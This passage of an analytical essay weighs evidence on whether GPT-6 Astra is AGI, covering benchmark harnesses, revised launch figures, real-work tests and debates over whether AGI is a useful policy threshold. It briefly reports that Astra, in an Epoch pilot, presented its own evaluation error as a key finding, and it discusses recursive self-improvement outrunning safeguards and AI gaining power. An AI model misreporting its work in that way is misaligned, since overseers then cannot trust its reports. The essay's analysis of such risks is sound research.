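| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (inferred) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which model scores highest. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 with an adapter but trails it by almost 11 points without one. With an adapter, the leading models score near the maximum and barely differ, while their standard scores are spread over more than 30 points.

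### Why one model got two scores

A model playing one of these games receives a new request at every turn. With the standard harness, it sees the current state of the game and any notes it wrote earlier, but not the rest of its earlier reasoning. If it worked out on turn 12 that a lever rotates a bridge but didn't write that down, it has to discover it again. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter condenses the older parts so the model can still use them.

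ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Much of the benefit probably came from remembering the game so far, because the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none," which should have left little hidden reasoning to preserve. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times faster.

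The scoring rule probably widened the gap because it squares a system's efficiency. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, the same as a model that played perfectly but failed outright on games worth 37% of the total. Forgetting could have lowered Astra's score both by adding actions and by causing it to fail games.

TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. GPT-5.6 Sol also had access to OpenAI's memory features. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI tested Sol in July with its reasoning retained and older conversation condensed, and said that it beat Opus 5. But Sol still scored far below the maximum, which Astra reached with much the same help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is also misleading in describing the adapter as proprietary software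 that rivals cannot use. The adapter depends on documented features that any developer can call, and Google's models now have an equivalent.

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models from different companies compare when each gets the same minimal help, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory tools its maker designed for it. The adapter's results are closer to what a customer building a product with Astra would get.

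The choice is harder for a claim about AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But the people who set the baseline kept their memories between moves, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn by wiping their thoughts after every turn and leaving them only their notes. The adapter is the fairer comparison with people in this respect. A harness becomes unfair when it brings in a human's knowledge of the games, which a general memory feature does not do. In early tests, researchers built a harness around three public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but left it at 0% on a different one.

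In April the foundation said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, though it predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models. It has since started publishing both scores, with labels.

### Why ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% figure and quoted Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra had in effect matched human performance on the benchmark. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone, but also wrote in its own post on the results that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said that evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

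ARC Prize's main reason is that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules, a limited set of moves and a definite way to win, and much of life has none of these. The foundation had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has shown this for one kind of skill and by one measure of efficiency, the number of actions. It is still far behind humans on cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting actions is defensible because it shows how much experience a learner needs, but "as efficiently as a human" could reasonably refer to either actions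 or cost.

### Figures that changed after the launch

Independent testers produced the ARC-AGI-3 figures, but OpenAI itself measured many of the other numbers in its launch post, and some of those changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and then put it back with different numbers. The company said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reasons had nothing to do with the figures.

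| Figure in OpenAI's post | First version | Late afternoon, September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

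Astra's own FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so readers saw it leading Fable 5.1 in mathematics by about 10 points when the page first appeared, almost 20 later that afternoon and about 15 the next day.

OpenAI said that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes support an innocent explanation. Two of Anthropic's models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's results show 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower one, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a better one. The post stated that its scores were the highest achieved at any reasoning effort.

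Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, think that "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the best possible score, may also be involved. They complained that OpenAI's technical document on Astra did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. With 100 questions, the difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it would be 220 answers and would need an explanation. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less surprised, because developers are often still adjusting a model and its settings in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to say what changed in a test whenever they revise a score, which would take little work and would let outsiders distinguish a correction from a search for the best number.

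Astra stayed in first place on these tests after every revision, and the fair ARC-AGI-3 comparison does not depend on the revisions. But they weaken any case for AGI that relies on the company's own figures, because a skeptic could not have worked out where those figures came from.

### Whether the tests are an endless chase

ARC-AGI-1 was a serious challenge for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about 16 months before a model passed 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months, if the adapter score counts. In July, when the best score was 7.8%, Alberto predicted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. That took about two months. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. A company that believes it has built AGI could fairly complain that its critics will always produce another test, and ask them to name a result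 they would accept.

The foundation calls the gap between AI and human abilities "definitionally a moving target." In doing so, it answers the charge of bad faith but concedes the company's main point. A series of tests like this can provide evidence against a claim of AGI but can never fully confirm one.

A better reply from defenders of the series is that each round shows which abilities are still missing. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The abilities that ARC-AGI-2 measures were not enough for the games in ARC-AGI-3.

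In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff also looked for the reasons behind the low scores. They reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning with AI tools, then checked the findings by hand. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to turn this into a rule for the whole game. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on the wrong theory. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level while misunderstanding what its clicks did, then carried the mistake into the second level and never recovered.

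Astra's play looked different. Its notes recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had made up, and ARC Prize concluded that it was building a working model of each game. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The benchmark's makers had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win.

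One weakness of the reply is that the replays came from the standard harness, which discards most of a model's thinking after each move. A model tested that way would be expected to have trouble carrying lessons from one level to the next. The test software may therefore explain why models seemed to lack some abilities in the spring. Early experiments with other harnesses gave mixed results, since better software rescued Opus 4.6 in one game but did not help it in another.

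If the aim of the ARC-AGI series is to find tasks that ordinary people manage and AI systems don't, the series could in principle end when its designers can no longer find any. ARC-AGI-4 may depart from that aim. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap," meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. AI has already contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and most adults will never prove a new theorem. If most people fail the new tasks, a low score would not show that a system falls short of human ability, and the complaint about moving goalposts would be justified. The foundation could avoid this by choosing kinds of invention that ordinary people find easy, such as making up a game to keep a bored child busy.

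### Whether a harder test is a better one

A test's difficulty is separate from its construct validity. Reciting 10,000 digits of pi is very hard but is almost no evidence of general intelligence. The argument for harder tests depends on its second step, which concerns preparation, and a test can be new without being harder than the last one. ARC-AGI-1 is now easy for leading models, but equally easy tasks in a format nobody had seen might reveal more about how they learn than a longer version of ARC-AGI-3.

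The foundation's own competition shows why preparation matters. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that teams enter systems built specifically for the benchmark. In 2026 the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, though on different games and under different rules. The winner of the ARC-AGI-2 track scored 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. A model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on that track's public leaderboard. Nobody considers these systems AGI, because a high score is evidence of generality only if the system wasn't built or trained for the test.

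Outsiders cannot easily check that condition for a commercial model. ARC Prize controls the harness and the hidden games, but not what a developer trains on. By the spring, people and programs had played ARC-AGI-3 more than a million times, and a developer could generate any number of similar games to train on. ARC Prize's post on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did so. The hidden games differ enough from the public ones to make simple memorization unlikely, but the second step of the argument becomes harder to satisfy each month that a format is public.

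If Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a leap in general ability, it should have improved on other tests too. But the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its intelligence index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it did worse on some tests of professional work. Although Live Science treats this as contradicting OpenAI's results, both can be right, because a system can get much better at exploring unfamiliar games without getting better at answering customers' questions about their bank accounts. If both are right, ARC-AGI-3 measures a narrower ability than the word "general" suggests.

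ARC Prize argues that the games place the same demands on an AI agent as real work, where it will meet websites, forms and internal tools that nobody described to it in advance. Researchers could test this by comparing how models with very different ARC-AGI-3 scores handle office software they have never encountered. Dhar and colleagues found that ARC-AGI scores did not reliably predict usefulness in practice, which is a reason to run this test before relying on ARC Prize's claim.

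## Tests drawn from real work and repeated attempts

Testers can check whether an AI system can do a job by giving it tasks that people do for pay and grading the results as an employer would. Some testers also require the system to succeed on every attempt, because a bookkeeper, for example, has to get the payroll right every month. The tasks are usually ordinary, but they are difficult because real work involves vague instructions and standards that nobody has fully written down.

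### Trying to automate the testers' own jobs

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave the best AI agents available three tasks that people had done there, most of them his own. The agents failed all three, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a larger version that his colleagues built later. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

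Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if a person had made it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, yet it produced a chart with too much information.

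A hurried reader could easily miss some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was evaluating so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

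Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra later matched it. A research firm choosing between them would learn much more from the tasks than from the index.

The study is small, though. With 11 tasks, a 17-point gap is about what you'd get if one model did two tasks perfectly, the other scored zero on both, and they were equal on the rest. The models had one attempt per task, so nobody can tell how much the scores would change on a second try. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. The staff had dropped one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably in one try most of the time. They now partly automate that step,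 which at least suggests that the graders weren't grading to protect their own jobs.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Epoch's tasks are demanding, but a system can also be unreliable at very simple ones. Google's Humanity's First Exam tests for this with 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, an older benchmark of expert-level questions on which Astra scored 57.2%.

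Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started with AI failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The final questions come in families of four closely related versions.

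Kelly and colleagues then scored 18 models in several ways. On a single try, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Given several tries, each of the five gave at least one correct answer in every family. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further. One was consistent on only 18.6% of families, though it solved nearly all of them at least once.

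Some of the drop follows from repetition alone. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If another model always fails the same 3% of questions, its score will stay at 97% however often testers repeat them. Both models would score the same on a single try, but people could learn which questions the second gets wrong and handle those themselves, while they would have to check everything the first does.

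Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. A company that wants a system to read photographs of electricity meters therefore has more reason to worry about errors than one that wants it to sort typed letters.

The 85.8% figure probably understates how reliable the leading models are in everyday use, because it comes from questions that some model had already failed. It also can't be compared directly with human performance, since most people can count mugs but few would get every such question right on every attempt. In these results, leading models still occasionally fail at things an eight-year-old can do, which supports a mild version of the prediction Toby Walsh made to Information Age about such tasks.

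Humanity's First Exam will need updating like any other benchmark. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports that leading models made significant progress over six months, and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

Testers can apply the same strictness to professional work. In Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent benchmark, a model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid program spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

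That result is compatible with quite different single-attempt scores. If the model always gets the same 62.5% of questions right and never the others, its single-attempt score is also 62.5%. If all the questions are equally hard for it and its errors are independent, the score is about 91%, because 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. The actual score must lie between these limits, and a buyer would want to see the results for each question.

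Small error rates add up over a long job. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never corrects itself, will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time. This is pessimistic, since agents often notice and fix their errors. Kelly and colleagues did not test how errors add up, because they limited the exam to single questions so that the scores would reflect the model and not its harness.

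### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and in 2025 the company published a benchmark of such work, GDPval. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. A task might be to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

Professionals from the same field compare the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's as better, as good or worse. When OpenAI tested seven leading models this way, the best were approaching the quality of the experts' work, according to Gizmodo.

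This is a fairer standard than a multiple-choice exam, but it leaves out two things an employer cares about. It doesn't measure how bad the failures are, so a care plan that graders rank as slightly worse counts the same as one that would harm the patient. It also leaves out all the work in a job that doesn't arrive as a written assignment. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI conceded this when it published GDPval.

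Whole projects are much harder for AI systems. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance jobs, including architecture, animation and web apps, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 still failed on more than four in five projects, though the success rate is rising quickly and stronger models have come out since.

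The independent evidence on GPT-6 Astra's professional work comes from tests other than GDPval. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scored 1,562 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,662 on AA-Briefcase, an Artificial Analysis benchmark of professional tasks. Artificial Analysis's overall index changed twice in the week after Astra's launch, and the ranking changed with it.

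| Version of the Artificial Analysis index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, in use at launch | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2, four days later | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis removed GPQA, which was saturated, and added tests of software work and office automation. It also raised the share of hidden test material from 20% to 45% to limit contamination. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 on the last of these revised versions of the tests. Astra had only tied with Sol at launch, and the older mix of tests probably contributed to that tie.

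Astra and Fable 5.1 had equal totals but different strengths. Fable did better at knowledge work and scientific computing, while Astra did better at automating workflows and at software work in a terminal. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task, less than half of Fable's $7.63.

Any such total depends on which kinds of work the testers include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the fields in GDPval should not have been chosen by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but it makes GDPx poor evidence of general ability, which also includes ability in the omitted fields.

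GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, well ahead of Fable 5.2, but in the same month it finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Both results can be right, since designing chips and writing short research reports are different jobs. Buyers therefore have to find a test that resembles their own work. Some companies try the model themselves. Every, a company of about 30 people, gave GPT-6.2 Astra its usual coding, writing and design work, and nobody who tried it switched to it. The newsletter thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes that verdict along with praise from people who use the model for mathematics.

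### Ten tasks and a pass mark of eight

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus returned to the list when he answered Huang in September.

Seven of the tasks are things that some people do in the course of ordinary life or work:

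- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check

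The other three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

A system that did all seven ordinary tasks would still fail, because it would need at least one of the prizewinning tasks to reach the pass mark of eight out of ten. Forrester objects that several requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI, and the pass mark supports this objection. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so a system that did six might still match most people across the board. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but failing would be little evidence that a system falls short of human level. The judges would also have to rely on taste to decide whether work deserves a Pulitzer.

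Astra's record on the list is mixed. Its scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the strategy game Slay the Spire are relevant to the video game task. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its Slay the Spire runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Because models might have been trained on a great deal of text about a game that is almost ten years old, Epoch also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, while the best human players win about 95%. The video game task requires only the basics, which Astra seems to manage.

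On mathematics, the AGI Society separates Astra's achievements from those of another system. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra converted it into a form that a computer could check. The conversion is evidence that Astra can do the last of the seven ordinary tasks. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't count toward a claim that Astra is AGI.

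### Proposed tests that Astra has not taken

The AGI Society's comparison covers much more than the Marcus-Brundage list. It compares Astra's published results with proposals dating back to Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for that game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for. It found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

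Astra's scores on tests that resemble work are respectable but far from perfect. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which uses multi-step professional assignments, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Some older proposals require a body. In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A language model could attempt this only by controlling a robot, though that is becoming more plausible. The newsletter thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%.

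The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people ordinarily do for pay. Epoch's 11 tasks and GDPval's 1,320 are small samples of that work, and neither set requires a system to hold a job for months.

A claim that a system has general ability also covers the areas where it hasn't been tested, and the comparison shows how much of that claim rests on extrapolation. A person could still be called "intelligent" without passing every test on the Society's list.

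### How a buyer or regulator can use the results

A buyer doesn't have to extrapolate as far. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write, and checking an AI draft takes 15. If the analyst has to start again on a third of the drafts, each report takes 35 minutes on average, so the system is worth using even though it fails often. If the task takes 10 minutes to do and 8 to check, the same failure rate raises the average to more than 11 minutes, and using the system wastes time.

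The calculation makes the risky assumption that the analyst catches the mistakes. In Astra's botched pilot experiment, for example, the report presented an error as a discovery. A buyer therefore also needs to know how often a system's mistakes look like good work. Having another copy of the model check the results may not help much, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

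Where a mistake could injure someone, a regulator could set the acceptable failure rate in advance. It might require the seller of a system that reads medication labels to test it on labels from the hospitals that will use it, including smudged and badly photographed ones. To meet a limit of 0.1%, the system would have to read about 3,000 labels in a row without an error. The regulator would have to repeat the test when the model, the software around it or the labels changed. It could apply the same rule to a simple label scanner and to a system that everyone agreed was AGI.

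## The case for leaving the question open, and when it holds

A hospital regulator can limit how often a system misreads medication labels without knowing whether the system is AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think almost every decision about AI can be made the same way. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argued that a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not actionable" because it gives businesses, policymakers and people who work on safety no reason to do anything differently. If they are right, it does little harm that nobody can verify the claims of September 2026, because even a verified answer would be useless.

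### Why a declaration might change nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to differ from the atomic bomb, though many people picture it as a similar goal, one that a country or company reaches on a particular day and that changes the world at once. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the bomb, could treat it as a milestone because a nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the builders have succeeded, and because the effects followed quickly. The bomb contributed to a rapid end to the Second World War and reshaped international politics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of AI ability has special significance, so nothing would correspond to the explosion, and they expect AGI's effects to depend on what people do with it over many years.

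Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to OpenAI's o3 model, which several prominent commentators had called a kind of AGI. They didn't think this was crazy. They asked readers to imagine a much better system with the same design, one that could find any web page it needed and download and run any program. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It might well satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to fail badly at many real-world tasks. A business that knew only that this system was AGI would still not know whether to use it.

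Narayanan and Kapoor next consider how quickly such a system could change the economy. A technology affects the economy through diffusion, the process by which people and organizations adopt it. Companies have to build useful products, train staff and reorganize work, and governments have to adapt laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for so long. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect AGI to cause sudden mass unemployment. They argue that as machines make some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do.

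They apply the same reasoning to the rivalry between the United States and China. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models, so neither country can keep its methods secret for long, and a lead of a few months matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive. The country that puts AI to better use will gain more than the one that builds AGI first. A footnote sets military AI aside, which weakens this part of the argument. A few months' lead could matter most in a war, and how quickly companies reorganize is a poor guide to how quickly an army would adopt a new weapon.

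Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about catastrophic risk depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system can solve the tasks people set it. Power is its ability to change its environment, which depends on what people connect it to and what they allow it to do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, order materials and direct experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, but ordering materials is a power because someone has to give the system an account and a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep a system under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that development has no critical point after which control is impossible. They expect companies to have good business reasons not to deploy poorly supervised AI, and want regulators to strengthen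 those reasons where necessary.

They also use the distinction to criticize the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether a system does so depends on the world as well as on the system. An AI system can't do everything a medical researcher does, for instance, unless it is allowed to run large experiments on people, which they think society should not allow. No laboratory test could settle whether a system meets this definition, and people could only say that it had been AGI in retrospect, after it had spread through the economy.

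The AI Snake Oil essay makes two separate claims, that nobody will be able to tell when a company has built AGI and that the answer wouldn't affect what anyone should do. If the second claim is right, being unable to tell is harmless. Otherwise it is a serious problem, and the essay's arguments about definitions and hindsight make it look worse.

### Naming the event that would matter

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about language. In a 2026 essay, she compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. When AI systems were still far from AGI, the term pointed in a useful direction and its exact meaning made little difference. The best systems are now inside the cloud, beyond some people's definitions and far short of others'. She argues that people won't simply know AGI when they see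 it, noting that serious commentators announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was at least a decade away.

She advises anyone who expects AGI to transform the world to say which development would cause the change, and why. She gives four examples:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to a very rapid increase in AI abilities
- AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause enormous and permanent job losses
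- AI that could supply its own energy and chips, and so would no longer need people
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it

Following this advice would still require verification. Consciousness is probably harder to establish than AGI. A company could measure how much of its own research AI was doing, but outsiders would know only what the company told them. AI that adapts as well as people do is close to Chollet's definition of AGI, so the difficulties of testing for it have already come up in the ARC-AGI series. Toner's list is still an improvement because each item comes with a reason to care about it, which suggests who should respond. Labor ministries, for example, should watch for AI that is as adaptable as people, even if they don't care whether it is conscious.

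Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) view the stakes very differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they say they think AI is best compared with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and they expect rival states to threaten to sabotage one another's most ambitious AI projects. But they too would drop AGI as a threshold for policy, although Hendrycks led the attempt to define it by ten cognitive abilities later that year. They want governments to watch instead for abilities that could cause mass harm: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They point out that an AI system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car.

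People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree, for different reasons, that the AGI label is a poor guide to action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nothing sudden to happen when a system reaches AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that something sudden could happen before then. Anyone persuaded only by the second reason would still want governments to prepare for an emergency.

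Sarma and colleagues recommend a trigger for each kind of policy, and none of the triggers is the arrival of AGI. Security measures should take effect when a system first demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can start once the effects on jobs are visible, but governments need to build the programs that deliver it years in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts.

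Their report also contains evidence that people do act on the label. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare. "Not actionable" is therefore better as advice on how to treat the label than as a description of how people treat it. Officials who hear that AGI has arrived may well act on the news, and their response will depend on a definition they may never have discussed.

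### When events could outrun the evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where it relies on having plenty of time. Sarma and colleagues accept that electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but warn against expecting AI to take as long. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help organizations adopt it.

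Using a product is different from reorganizing work around it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the longer essay that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument builds on, cites an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens replies that such surveys leave out use by software and businesses and probably miss the heaviest users. The study's figures are now more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of current use.

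Her more important objection is that slow adoption reflects institutions much more than the technology. A transformation could take 50 years and still be unlike any before it, because AI can do the thinking itself, while earlier inventions helped people think. Part of this disagreement is about the word "normal", which Narayanan and Kapoor also apply to electricity and the internet. They don't deny that AI could have effects as large. If the two sides disagree mainly about the distant future, their disagreement gives nobody a reason to check today whether a particular model is AGI.

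A harder objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that such a loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and end with models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant. All of this could happen inside one company, in which case slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks would not protect anyone.

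*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that during such a loop, AI abilities could also advance faster than the safeguards meant to contain them. Inspecting each step properly could prevent this, but it would slow the loop greatly, and a company or country in a race would be tempted to skip the inspections. An outside body that began investigating only once the system was obviously dangerous would be too late.

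Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to runaway progress. They argued that AI already automated a significant part of AI research in 2025, and that other things still held progress back, such as the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they admitted they could be wrong, and called for early warning systems for it. They also argued that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, because a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

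This concession is compatible with their main claim but narrows it. They accept that AI could reach at least one threshold that would require a response, and deny only that AGI is that threshold. Their statement that a declaration of AGI has no implications for safety is harder to defend. If systems that count as AGI are much more likely to be able to improve themselves, learning that a system is AGI is a reason to examine it more closely.

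oliviahelens disputes the distinction between capability and power, arguing that intelligence has always tended to bring power. The most powerful people may not be the cleverest, she argues, but they hire clever people, and an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. She doubts that commercial caution will hold back companies that are racing one another, and notes that the US armed forces already use AI widely.

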